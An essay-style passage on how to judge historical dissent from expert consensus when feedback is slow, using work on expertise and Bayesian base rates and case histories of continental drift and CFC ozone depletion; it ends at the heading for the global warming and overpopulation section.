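# Historical dissent from expert consensus on questions with slow feedback

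## What slow feedback does to a dispute between experts and dissenters

An expert consensus is the view that a great majority of relevant specialists hold at a given time. A dissent is a reasoned position against that view, or a warning that the responsible experts or official bodies do not share at the time. Many disputes between experts and dissenters end quickly because somebody runs an experiment or the patient recovers. In others, feedback is slow, meaning that years or decades pass between a claim and any observation that could show it right or wrong.

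Experts and dissenters have had disputes of this sort over continental drift, the thinning of the ozone layer, global warming, overpopulation, the Year 2000 computer problem and nuclear winter. People still cite these cases when they argue over new warnings, including those about artificial intelligence, usually to show either that experts ridiculed someone who was right or that a widely feared disaster did not happen. Both kinds of example are easy to find, so a few hand-picked ones prove little.

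### When experience makes a judgment trustworthy

Outsiders trust experts mostly because experts have had practice, but practice does not always produce skill. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein examined when it does in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Klein had spent much of his career studying the good snap decisions of fire commanders, and Kahneman had spent much of his showing how intuitive judgment goes wrong. They expected to disagree but mostly did not, and both concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust when two conditions hold. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, which are things a person can notice that have a stable link to what happens next. The person must also have had the chance to learn those cues, through long practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

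Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some of them could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, although at first they could not explain how. Stock pickers do not meet the regularity condition, because if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Firefighters in a skyscraper with unexpected damage to its heat shielding do have regularity, since fire obeys the same physics there as anywhere, but they have never fought a fire like it. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report that researchers have broadly agreed since the 1990s that expertise exists but emerges only under identifiable conditions.

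The same person can meet the conditions for expertise in one task but not in another, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. Auditors may judge accounts receivable well and signs of fraud badly, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. An intelligence analyst gets plenty of feedback on short-term judgments and grows confident, then carries that confidence into long-term judgments even without the same skill, because feedback on long-term failures is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". Confidence can also persist despite evidence of failure. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and results from the training school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing. He still felt, with each new candidate, that he could predict how the candidate would do. The certainty of a specialist or a dissenter is therefore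 weak evidence of who is right.

In *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?*, the psychologist Robin Hogarth (2002) distinguishes between kind learning environments, which give people timely and truthful feedback on their judgments, and wicked ones, where feedback is missing or misleading. In a wicked environment, people can become confident in responses that are quite inaccurate. His best-known example is a New York physician of the early twentieth century who had a reputation for spotting typhoid early. The physician felt each patient's tongue before predicting the disease. Because he did not wash his hands, he infected the people whose illness he predicted, and every case seemed to confirm his skill.

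*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) made the idea more exact by separating the setting in which people learn from the target setting in which they apply what they learned. An environment is kind when the information in the two settings matches, apart from random error, and wicked when it differs systematically. For example, a personnel manager who hires only applicants who score above 10 on a test never sees how the low scorers would have performed, and hiring more high scorers will not provide that information. Specialists in a slow dispute are in much the same position, because they have to learn about the climate decades from now, or the sky after a nuclear war, from what they have been able to observe so far.

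Specialists can still know things about distant events. Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, and an explicit calculation can rest on parts that people have tested many times. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, imagines a forecast of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130. Ordinary people cannot check it today, but anyone there on the day will be able to. If bystanders have repeatedly seen the same forecasters' claims of this kind come true, an outsider has good grounds to trust the next one without learning any astronomy. Trust in a long-range claim should therefore depend largely on how much of the reasoning has already faced a quick test and how much is judgment that no result has ever corrected. The dissenter's reasoning needs the same inspection, since slow feedback deprives both sides of correction.

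An intermediate test is an observation that bears on a long-range claim before the final outcome is known. In *Living in an inadequate world*, Yudkowsky argues that picking the right side in an existing dispute between experts takes far less work than making an original contribution. He picks sides partly by watching who gets near-term predictions right. He also recommends betting. After experiments had ruled out 90 percent of the possible mass range for the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists had predicted, he bet 25 dollars at even odds that it would not be discovered. He lost, and from then on trusted physicists' other predictions more. But a bet made in 1912 on whether the continents move could not have been settled for decades.

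### Why the answer comes late

Feedback is slow for different reasons, and the reason affects what evidence can eventually settle a dispute. Some effects build up slowly. Carbon dioxide accumulates in the air over many years and the oceans absorb much of the extra heat, so any warming trend takes decades to stand out from normal variation in the weather. Waiting is enough to settle a dispute of this kind, provided someone keeps records.

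In other disputes the effect, if it exists, is already there, but nobody has an instrument that can detect it. When the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents move, no surveyor could measure the width of the Atlantic to within a few centimetres, and nobody had mapped the ocean floor in any detail. Without new tools, waiting would not have helped geologists.

The hardest claims to test concern an event that happens only once, that people avert, or that nobody must ever try. Smoke from cities burning after a nuclear war might cool the planet, for example, but the only direct test is a nuclear war. Hogarth points out that taking one action can prevent a person from learning what the alternatives would have led to. The typhoid physician's forecasts were self-fulfilling, but a warning can prove false because people heed it, and afterwards a sound warning looks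 the same as an empty one. The standard example is the Year 2000 computer problem.

### Dissent about what, and from whom

Wegener proposed that the continents had moved, which would explain why coastlines, rocks and fossils match on opposite sides of an ocean. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would thin the ozone layer that shields life from ultraviolet light. People call both of these dissent, but a warning like Molina and Rowland's calls for action before the evidence is complete. Geologists can usually wait for evidence for or against an explanation of the past like Wegener's, and that evidence may already be in the ground.

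Mistakes about a warning therefore do damage in either direction. A false alarm, where the harm is absent or far smaller than claimed, wastes money and credibility, while ignoring a sound warning allows the harm it predicted. It can be sensible to act on a warning that is probably wrong, just as people insure houses that will probably never burn, but there is no similar reason to believe an explanation that is probably wrong.

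Whom the dissenter contradicts also matters, because specialists, scientists in neighbouring fields, official bodies and the public may hold different views at the same time. Guy Callendar, a British engineer who argued in 1938 that carbon dioxide was already warming the climate, contradicted leading meteorologists. A person who denies such warming today contradicts climate scientists and the national academies but agrees with many members of the public. Many ecologists supported the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who warned in 1968 of mass famine, though many economists disagreed with him. By 1999 so many governments had taken up the warning about the Year 2000 problem that the dissenter was the one who called it overblown. A claim that "the experts" held some view is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which specialists held it and when, and gives evidence that they did, such as a survey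 or a run of published papers.

### Fixing the claim before the verdict

Dissenters usually make several claims, so a friendly judge and a hostile one can reach different verdicts by remembering different claims. Wegener held that the continents had moved, and he also suggested forces that might have moved them. Ehrlich held that population growth strains the food supply, and he also wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. The remedy is to write down the core claim before looking at the outcome, along with the date by which it should have come true, the size of the effect, and any condition attached to it, such as "unless governments act".

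A dissent is vindicated if later evidence confirmed its core claim, refuted if later evidence showed the claim to be false, and unresolved if the evidence has not settled it. A verdict can also be partial, since a forecaster can get the direction of a change right but its size badly wrong, or describe a real harm but predict it thirty years too early. If a judge has to label such cases "right" or "wrong", the label will mostly reflect the judge's sympathies.

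### Base rates and odds

With verdicts in hand one can count. The base rate is the share of cases of a given kind in which the dissent proved right, and the reference class is the set of past cases from which that share comes. The base rate gives a starting point for a new dissent about which one knows nothing else. Further facts then shift the estimate, and the size of the shift depends on the likelihood ratio: how many times more often a feature appears among dissents that proved right than among those that proved wrong. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, sets out the rule for combining the two in terms of odds:

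posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

In an invented example, a historian examines 100 dissents and finds 10 vindicated and 90 refuted, so the prior odds of vindication are 10:90, or 1:9. Six of the 10 vindicated dissenters (60 percent) and 18 of the 90 refuted ones (20 percent) had made near-term predictions that came true, so the likelihood ratio for this feature is 60/20, or 3. A new dissent with the feature has odds of 1:9 × 3 = 3:9, or 1:3. That is a 25 percent probability of vindication, so the dissent is still three times as likely to be wrong as right. Direct counting gives the same probability, since 6 of the 24 dissents with the feature were vindicated.

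Choosing which cases to count is harder than the arithmetic. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the probability of an event can depend on how we classify it, and that this is a problem for every major interpretation of probability, including those that treat probability as a personal degree of belief. If the historian had counted only dissents by working specialists, the prior odds might have been 1:4, and the same feature would have raised them to 3:4, or about 43 percent. Unresolved cases make the estimate more uncertain. If there were 40 in addition to the original 100, the true base rate could be anywhere from 7 to 36 percent, depending on how they turn out. The list may also be skewed by a selection effect, because some cases are more likely than others to be remembered. A list of dissenters taken from textbooks has the same defect as an example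 given by Hogarth and colleagues, in which journalists study only successful businesses to learn what makes a business succeed.

The likelihood ratio is also a way to work out what a consensus is worth as evidence. Goldman asks how much a second expert's agreement should add for an outsider who has already heard the first. Let H be the disputed claim, and let X and Y stand for the first and second expert's believing it. Then

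P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

where P(X | H) means the probability of X if H is true. The last factor carries everything the second expert contributes. If that expert would go along with the first whether or not H is true, the factor equals 1 and the second opinion adds nothing. The following need not be blind. An expert who agrees 80 percent of the time adds nothing either, so long as it is 80 percent in both cases. Agreement has weight to the extent that each expert could have caught an error the others missed, for example by running a separate experiment or by trying in earnest to refute the first expert's reasons.

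Goldman thinks an outsider can often presume some independence of this kind among scientists, who have reason to criticise one another. But he adds that people in one field often share influences, and that a whole discipline can share a bias. As evidence that money can be a source of bias, he cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs. Of those sponsored by non-profits, 38 percent reached unfavourable conclusions, but only 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies did. A shared mistake like this can last much longer when no outcome exposes it. The same reasoning applies to dissenters, so a thousand followers who repeat one dissenter's argument count for about as much as the dissenter alone.

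### The six disputes

The dates below are those of an early and influential statement of each claim.

| Dispute | Core claim | Date | Main opponents | Kind of later test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continental drift | The continents once formed a single landmass and have moved apart | 1912 | Most geologists and geophysicists, above all in North America | New measurements |
| Ozone depletion | CFCs will thin the ozone layer | 1974 | CFC manufacturers and some atmospheric scientists | New measurements |
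| Global warming | Carbon dioxide from burning fuel warms the climate | 1938 | Leading meteorologists at first; later, industry groups and a minority of scientists | Forecasts against the temperature record |
| Overpopulation | Population will outrun food, and hundreds of millions will starve in the 1970s | 1968 | Many economists | Forecasts against the record of food and famine |
| Year 2000 computer problem | Programs that store years as two digits will fail widely unless programmers repair them | 1993 | Managers slow to pay for repairs; later, commentators who thought the danger overblown | Comparison of those who prepared with those who did not |
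| Nuclear winter | Smoke from cities burning after a nuclear war would darken the sky and severely cool the planet | 1983 | Some atmospheric scientists and defence officials | Computer simulation |

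## Case histories ended by new measurements: continental drift and ozone depletion

Geologists argued for more than fifty years about whether continents move, and the argument over CFCs and the ozone layer lasted about thirteen. New measurements ended both arguments. They confirmed the dissenters' core claims but showed that the dissenters had much of the detail wrong.

### Wegener's case for moving continents

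In 1910 Alfred Wegener noticed on a map that the two coasts of the Atlantic would fit together, as others had long before him. Pellegrini (2019), in *Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate*, traces the idea to the geographer Abraham Ortelius, who wrote in 1596 that earthquakes and flood had torn America away from Europe and Africa. The paper also names more than a dozen later versions, including one that the American geologist Frank Taylor published in 1910. Wegener's contribution was to build a case from several sciences, first in lectures and short papers in 1912, then in a book published in 1915 and revised until 1929.

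The continents matched in their rocks as well as their coastlines. *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution* recounts that geologists already knew of a similar sequence of sediments, the Gondwana series, in South America, Africa, India, Australia and Antarctica, and that Wegener showed how closely the South African layers resembled the Brazilian ones. He used fossils to estimate roughly when the continents separated. Africa and South America shared many plants and animals in the Paleozoic era, which ended about 250 million years ago, but far fewer after the Cretaceous, the last period of the dinosaurs. He also cited living animals, such as earthworms, that are unlikely to have crossed an ocean.

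Moraines, the heaps of rubble that glaciers leave behind, also show that ice covered South Africa, Argentina, southern Brazil, India and Australia about 300 million years ago. A single polar ice cap could explain this if those lands were then together near the South Pole. If they were where they are now, the ice would have covered a large part of the southern hemisphere and extended across the equator into India, while northern lands had a tropical climate.

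Many geologists explained the shared fossils with land bridges that had since sunk into the ocean. Wegener objected that continents are made of lighter rock than the ocean floor and therefore float higher, so a large strip of land could not simply sink. That objection still holds, and a land bridge would also have done little to explain the ice.

Wegener was much weaker on how continents move and how fast. He pictured them ploughing through the ocean floor, and suggested that the tides and a slight pull toward the equator from the Earth's rotation might move them. Critics replied that both forces were far too weak. He also dated the final separation of North America from Europe to the Quaternary, roughly the last 2.6 million years, but the Atlantic has been opening for about 200 million years.

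Such a recent separation would require continents to move quickly, and Wegener believed that Danish expeditions had detected this movement in Greenland. Their longitude readings, taken decades apart, seemed to show it shifting west by as much as tens of metres a year. Krill (2011), in *Fixists vs. Mobilists in the Geology Contest of the Century, 1844-1969*, explains that continents move only a few centimetres a year. Greenland could have moved a few metres at most between the first and last readings, far less than the errors in the measurements. Wegener was right to look for an intermediate test, but the instruments of the day could only give him a false positive.

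Wegener's core claim that continents move was vindicated, but his claims about the forces, the speed and some of the dates were refuted. A critic in 1930 who attacked his account of the forces was right on that point, and could easily have concluded that the rest of the theory was wrong too.

### Opinion in America, Europe and the southern hemisphere

Historians have no opinion poll of geologists from the 1920s, so they infer their views from symposium papers, reviews and textbooks. The reaction to continental drift was generally negative but varied greatly by place. According to *The Rejection of Continental Drift* (Oreskes, 1999), American earth scientists were united against drift and even called it "unscientific", while their European colleagues were receptive much earlier.

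Lumen Learning's *Developing the Theory* notes that geologists who did their fieldwork in the southern hemisphere thought the evidence for continental drift was clear. They knew the fossil plant *Glossopteris* and the mammal-like reptile *Lystrosaurus* from the rocks of several southern continents, and in 1937 the South African Alex du Toit gathered much evidence of this kind in *Our Wandering Continents*. Few North American geologists did research in the southern hemisphere. For Americans, drift was "the answer to questions that nobody was asking", according to *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2*, an essay from the American science-education group NCSE. The claim that experts rejected Wegener is therefore truest of the United States, and the philosopher Peter Vickers doubts that there was ever a solid consensus that the continents were fixed.

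Most histories of American opposition to continental drift give a large role to a symposium that the American Association of Petroleum Geologists held in New York in 1926. *American Intransigence* (2007) argues that the meeting mattered little compared with a 1928 volume that purported to contain its papers. It says that a few powerful geologists who ignored foreign opinion drove the rejection, which Bailey Willis and Charles Schuchert completed with coordinated articles in 1932. In the 1928 debate, Rollin Chamberlin complained that believing Wegener meant having to "forget everything which has been learned in the last 70 years".

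Krill puts much of the blame on leading textbook writers, including Schuchert, who taught generations of students that continents stay where they are. If that is right, then by Goldman's reasoning the agreement of geologists who had learned fixed continents from Schuchert's textbook added little weight to Schuchert's own opinion. It is hard to say how many geologists were in that position and how many had weighed the evidence themselves.

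### From magnetised rock to moving plates

By the 1940s continental drift had few followers. New instruments revived it, beginning with a very sensitive magnetometer. As lava cools, it becomes weakly magnetised in the direction of the Earth's field and stays that way, so an old rock records where the magnetic pole lay when the rock formed. In the 1950s Patrick Blackett's group in London measured English rocks and concluded that England had turned clockwise by 30 degrees and drifted north. The group's measurements of Indian rocks indicated that India had moved 7,000 kilometres north in 80 million years, or about 9 centimetres a year, which is a realistic speed.

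Keith Runcorn's group in Newcastle at first favored the view that the pole had wandered and the continents had stayed put. If so, rocks from every continent should record the same path for the pole. The group found a consistent gap between the paths recorded by European and North American rocks. The gap disappeared if the two continents had once been joined, and Runcorn accepted continental drift.

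Most geologists did not follow him. Many knew too little about paleomagnetism, the study of this ancient magnetisation, to judge the result, and the specialists themselves disagreed. Dan McKenzie, who later helped found plate tectonics, thought their hesitation was sensible. The results depended on untested assumptions about the Earth's ancient magnetic field, and magnetisation reveals a rock's original latitude but not its longitude. McKenzie added that long chains of reasoning are rarely correct in the earth sciences, because too many things can go wrong.

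Meanwhile oceanographers mapping the sea floor with echo sounders found that the ridge down the middle of the Atlantic belongs to a worldwide system 60,000 kilometres long, with earthquakes and an unusual flow of heat along it. They also found no sediment older than the middle of the Cretaceous, roughly 100 million years ago, which was odd if the oceans were nearly as old as the Earth. In 1960 the American geologist Harry Hess proposed an explanation, published in 1962, in which hot rock rises at the ridges, hardens into new sea floor and spreads away on both sides. The continents move with the sea floor, so they do not have to plough through it.

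Hess's idea soon led to a testable prediction. Geophysicists knew that the Earth's magnetic field occasionally reverses, and that strips of normally and reversely magnetised rock lie side by side on the ocean floor. In 1963 Fred Vine and his supervisor Drummond Matthews connected the two facts. If new floor forms at a ridge, each strip should record the field's direction when its rock hardened, and since the floor spreads both ways, the strips on one side of the ridge should mirror those on the other. Lawrence Morley in Canada independently had the same idea at about the same time, but *Nature* and the *Journal of Geophysical Research* both rejected his letters.

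The prediction covers distances as well as the pattern. If a reversal happened a million years ago and the matching boundary lies 40 kilometres from the ridge, the sea floor on that side has moved an average of 4 centimetres a year. At a steady speed, a boundary twice as old should lie twice as far from the ridge.

Walter Pitman, at the Lamont Observatory in New York, checked the pattern in several magnetic profiles across the Pacific-Antarctic Ridge. One of them, Eltanin-19, was strikingly symmetrical. When it was shown to the American Geophysical Union in April 1966, it "overwhelmed the audience", according to the historian William Glen. The Canadian geophysicist Tuzo Wilson had worked out in 1965 how the rock on either side of the fractures between ridge segments should slide if the sea floor is spreading. In November 1966 Lynn Sykes reported that earthquakes there showed the rock sliding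 as Wilson had predicted.

Opinion then changed quickly. Ursula Marvin, a geologist who wrote a history of the subject, dates the change among American scientists to the winter of 1966. Most of them had believed until then that the continents were stable, and by the spring of 1967 the reaction was "in full swing". That year McKenzie and Robert Parker described the Earth's surface as a set of rigid plates and showed how to treat their motion geometrically.

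The historian Henry Frankel explains well why the magnetic strips were so persuasive. They yielded a timetable of reversals in the Earth's magnetic field that agreed with those from two quite different methods researchers already had. Sea-floor spreading explains this agreement, and believers in fixed continents had no explanation for it, so it was very strong evidence for spreading.

A few people still rejected plate tectonics in the 1970s. A. A. and H. A. Meyerhoff were publishing criticisms of it as late as 1974, as Times Higher Education's *The shifting fortunes of drift* (2000), a review of Oreskes's book, notes. Matthew Nitecki and colleagues surveyed geologists about the theory and published the results in 1978. Most respondents accepted it. The survey is good evidence of how complete the change was a decade on, but not of what geologists thought in the 1920s, when nobody conducted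 one. Radio telescopes and satellites first measured the movement directly, at a few centimetres a year, in the 1980s, when few people still needed that evidence to be convinced.

### Whether drift failed for lack of a mechanism

The historical record does not fit well with the usual textbook account that geologists rejected drift because Wegener could not explain what moved the continents. That account would make the rejection easy to understand, and it implies a simple rule for later disputes, which is to be wary of dissenters who have no mechanism.

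The philosopher Rachel Laudan made the main objection in 1981. When geologists accepted plate tectonics, they could describe how the plates move but still did not know what force moves them. If the lack of a known cause was enough to reject drift in 1926, it should have been enough to reject plate tectonics in 1967. Laudan also thought that Wegener's difficulty had been worse than in the textbook account. Physicists held that the Earth's interior is solid, so any conceivable mechanism for drift would have contradicted them. Yet isostasy, the principle that the crust floats in balance on what lies below, contradicted them too, and geologists accepted it because the evidence was overwhelming. Laudan thought that strong enough evidence would have led them to accept drift as well, and that they finally accepted plate tectonics because its new predictions succeeded.

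The textbooks are partly right, because the lack of a mechanism probably made drift easier to dismiss. Hess did not identify the driving force, but he removed the need for continents to plough through the ocean floor, the part of Wegener's theory that looked physically absurd. A theory with an unknown cause is easier to accept than one that seems to require an impossible cause. But around 1930 the British geologist Arthur Holmes had already proposed much the same solution, in which currents of slowly moving rock inside the Earth carry the continents along. According to Krill, Wegener mentioned this idea himself in 1929. It persuaded few opponents, so supplying a mechanism was not enough to change people's minds.

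Oreskes also rejects the textbook explanation and argues that drift conflicted with how Americans thought geology should be done. By Pellegrini's summary, she contrasts Americans, who tried to reconstruct the Earth's history from the physical evidence they observed, with Europeans, who tried to reconstruct it from the laws of physics and chemistry. Many Americans also relied on John Pratt's version of isostasy, which did not allow the crust to be squeezed sideways. Accepting drift would have meant giving up methods and assumptions that seemed to them to work.

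### Whether the rejection was reasonable

The best defence of the sceptics is that Wegener's evidence was open to interpretation. In a 1988 paper Oreskes pointed out that it consisted mostly of similarities between coastlines, rock sequences or fossils, and competent geologists can disagree about how similar two rock sequences are. One of his few measurements, from Greenland, was badly wrong. The evidence of the 1960s consisted of measurements, which depend much less on the observer's judgement. McKenzie thought that nobody could have proposed plate tectonics much earlier, because the theory depends on plates being rigid. Their rigidity is obvious from the ocean floor, where earthquakes fall along narrow lines, but not on land.

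The alternatives to drift also had serious problems. Land bridges conflicted with isostasy, and fixed continents made the ancient ice very hard to explain. Krill, who read the original literature, concluded that early supporters of drift had much better evidence than geologists now realise, and that some opponents understood it better than they admitted. European geologists could read the same publications as the Americans and were more open to drift, so the evidence can hardly have compelled anyone to call it unscientific.

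In 1926, geologists therefore had good reason to withhold acceptance of drift, but not to rule it out. The American geologist Thomas Chamberlin, Rollin's father, had recommended a better course, the "method of multiple working hypotheses", in which a scientist develops several explanations at once before settling on any. Tuzo Wilson did this in the late 1950s and early 1960s, when he worked on a contracting Earth, an expanding Earth and convection currents at the same time. His work on convection currents led him to the basic idea of plate tectonics.

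Rachel Laudan and Larry Laudan proposed in 1989 that scientists have different standards for accepting a theory, and that consensus forms when a theory meets the strictest standard, which they took to be a successful new prediction. This fits the sudden change of 1966 and 1967, and suggests that a long disagreement need not mean that anyone is being foolish. Pellegrini objects to accounts that rest so heavily on evidence, and sees the dispute as a centuries-old contest between two styles of thought, one based on a stable Earth and the other on a changing one. That may help explain why so many earlier versions of drift failed to gain acceptance. It explains less well why a preference that had lasted for centuries gave way within a few months in the winter of 1966, just after the magnetic profiles came in.

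### Chlorine in the stratosphere

The ozone dispute began with a warning about the future, and it began from chemistry that people could test. Manufacturers liked CFCs because they react with almost nothing. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland asked what eventually becomes of a gas like that. In their 1974 paper in *Nature* they reasoned that CFCs would survive in the air for 40 to 150 years, long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom would then attack ozone (O3) in a cycle:

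Cl + O3 → ClO + O2

ClO + O → Cl + O2

In the first reaction, a chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, forming chlorine monoxide (ClO) and leaving ordinary oxygen (O2). In the second, the ClO reacts with a free oxygen atom, which produces another O2 and frees the chlorine to react again. The net effect is O3 + O → 2 O2. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a harmless compound.

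Chemists could measure each of these reactions in a laboratory, and the British scientist James Lovelock had already found CFCs in air over the open Atlantic. Most of the argument had therefore been tested quickly, like the astronomy behind Goldman's eclipse forecast. But nobody could detect the ozone loss itself, because the loss that the theory predicted for the 1970s was smaller than ozone's natural variation of several percent.

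Industry based its objections on this gap. Manufacturers said that the theory was an unproved hypothesis, that no one had detected any loss of ozone, and that governments should wait for evidence before restricting useful products. DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed them to be a hazard. Waiting for such evidence meant waiting until the loss was large enough to distinguish from natural variation. Because the gases last for a century, the loss would then continue for decades regardless of any restrictions. *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), the European Environment Agency's collection of case histories of hazards, dates the signal for action on CFCs to 1974 and says that misplaced certainty about the absence of harm delayed prevention in most of its cases.

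Molina and Rowland were dissenters among atmospheric scientists only briefly. In 1976 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences supported their basic chemistry, and in 1978 the United States banned CFCs from most spray cans. After that, disagreement came mainly from manufacturers and several European governments.

### Estimates that fell while the hole opened

The experts then tried to calculate how much ozone the world would eventually lose if emissions continued at about their current rate. The National Academy's estimate was about 7 percent in 1976 and about 16 percent in 1979. It fell to between 5 and 9 percent in 1982 and to between 2 and 4 percent in 1984.

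These changes came from honest laboratory work. Early in 1976, for example, Rowland's own group realised that chlorine monoxide can combine with nitrogen dioxide to form chlorine nitrate, which temporarily keeps the chlorine from destroying ozone, and the expected loss dropped. In 1977 other chemists found that a reaction involving nitric oxide runs much faster than anyone had assumed, and the expected loss rose again. To an outsider in 1984, though, this looked like a scare fading as the science improved.

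By then the ozone over Antarctica was already thinning every spring. Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey had readings from Halley Bay going back to 1957, made with an instrument that gauges ozone from the ultraviolet sunlight passing through it. Scientists measure ozone in Dobson units, 100 of which equal a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at ground-level temperature and pressure. The October average at Halley Bay fell from about 300 units in the 1960s to about 200 in 1984. The three published these findings in May 1985.

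A NASA satellite had also recorded the ozone loss. Its software flagged very low readings as probable errors, and the scientists in charge were still checking them when the British paper appeared. After the checks, their maps showed that the loss covered all of Antarctica. Scientists now define the ozone hole as the area where ozone falls below 220 Dobson units (Kovac, 2026, *The hole in the ozone layer is healing*).

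No model had predicted this, because the models contained only reactions between gases. In the gas phase most chlorine sits harmlessly in two compounds, hydrogen chloride and the chlorine nitrate that had lowered the estimates in 1976. In 1986 Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed that these two react with each other on the surface of cloud particles:

ClONO2 + HCl → Cl2 + HNO3

The stratosphere is normally too dry for clouds, but in the Antarctic winter a ring of wind called the polar vortex traps air over the continent, and the air gets cold enough for clouds of ice and frozen nitric acid to form. Chlorine gas (Cl2) builds up there in the dark. When the sun returns in spring, sunlight splits the gas into chlorine atoms, which destroy the ozone within weeks. The cycle that Molina and Rowland described needs free oxygen atoms, which are scarce in the polar spring, so a different cycle destroys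 most of the ozone. In that cycle, two molecules of chlorine monoxide combine, and sunlight then releases their chlorine.

Some other scientists thought that the winds had changed and were bringing up ozone-poor air from below, and others blamed nitrogen compounds linked to the solar cycle. In August and September 1987 a research aircraft flew from southern Chile into the ozone hole with instruments to measure ozone and chlorine monoxide. As it crossed the edge, chlorine monoxide rose steeply and ozone fell, which the chlorine explanation predicted and the other two explanations did not.

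Molina and Rowland were right in their core claim that CFCs would thin the ozone layer. But they had expected a gradual loss, greatest high in the stratosphere, and the first obvious damage was sudden, lower down and over Antarctica. The official experts did not predict this either. They had looked at the same reactions, so they could all agree and still have missed something, and the narrow range they gave in 1984 covered only the uncertainty they knew about. Such an omission could have made them overestimate or underestimate the danger, and in this case they underestimated it.

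### The treaty and the world without it

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that restricts ozone-depleting substances, on 16 September 1987, before the research flights over Antarctica had finished and before anyone had firmly established what caused the hole. The first version required countries only to halve CFC production by the end of the century. In March 1988, after a large scientific review had found ozone losses outside Antarctica too, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs, and in 1990 governments agreed to phase them out altogether. Countries have now phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the treaty.

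Because governments acted, nobody observed the full harm that Molina and Rowland had warned of. This is a mild form of the averted-disaster problem, because scientists measured the part of the harm that did happen and need a model only for the rest. Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues (2009) simulated a world in which production of ozone-depleting substances had kept growing by 3 percent a year. That world had lost 17 percent of its ozone by 2020 and 67 percent by 2065, compared with 1980. Severe loss over the poles lasted all year, and ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics collapsed in the 2050s. In the northern mid-latitudes, the ultraviolet radiation that burns skin more than doubled in summer.

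The result depends on fifty more years of growth in CFC use, which seems unlikely because governments and customers would have had to ignore increasingly obvious damage. The simulation is therefore better evidence of the effects of CFCs than of how much people would have kept using. Its chemistry is better supported, since it also has to account for the ozone hole that did appear.

The ozone layer is recovering slowly. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the last full scientific assessment, from 2022, projected a return to 1980 ozone levels by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The organization sponsors these assessments jointly with the UN Environment Programme. Since about 2000, the level of ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen about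 a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole. The core report of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's page *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

A single year's ozone hole is weak evidence of the trend. WMO (2026) reported that the 2025 hole was one of the weakest since 1992, with a maximum ozone deficit of 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributed its size to an unusually powerful polar vortex, and Newman estimated that it would have covered another 1 to 2 million square miles if ozone-destroying chemicals were still at their 2000 peak. To separate recovery from such weather effects, Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic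 ozone*, used a method from climate research, which is to look for the pattern a particular cause should leave in the data.

The treaty also exempts substances that factories use as raw material for other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5 percent would escape into the air. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, found that the exemption is slowing the ozone layer's recovery. Such use grew by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6 percent now escapes, according to *Repair delayed* (2026), an account of the study in the Indian magazine Down To Earth. Reimann and colleagues estimate a delay of about seven years in the middle latitudes, which would move recovery there to about 2073. That is much more than seven years after 2040, the date in the 2022 assessment, so the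 study presumably measures recovery differently.

### What case histories leave out

Histories like these can establish the order of events and what people knew at the time, which is enough to correct some popular beliefs. Holmes proposed convection currents as a mechanism for drift more than thirty years before geologists accepted it. The ozone hole had already formed when the official estimate of ozone loss was at its lowest.

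These case histories cannot supply a base rate, because people chose them after they knew the outcome. Hindsight also partly explains Wegener's place in the story. Pellegrini quotes the historian Robert Muir Wood, who wrote that geologists of the 1960s went "searching back for the founder of the revolution" and settled on one man. The European Environment Agency collection has the same limitation. Its editors asked specialists to trace the early warnings of fourteen well-known hazards, so a warning about a hazard that never materialised had little chance of being included.

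Some dissenters in the drift dispute were wrong, too. In the 1950s and early 1960s, the American oceanographer Bruce Heezen argued that the Earth is expanding, which would also explain why continents that once fitted together now lie apart. He was a leading expert on the sea floor, rejected fixed continents and had some of the same evidence as Hess, but he was wrong about the expansion. People who cite Wegener as a reason to listen to dissenters rarely mention the expanding Earth. A historian who counts only Wegener gets a success rate of 100 percent from this dispute. Adding Heezen lowers it to 50 percent, and the rate would change again with each forerunner or rival included.

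## Forecasts checked against the record: global warming and overpopulation

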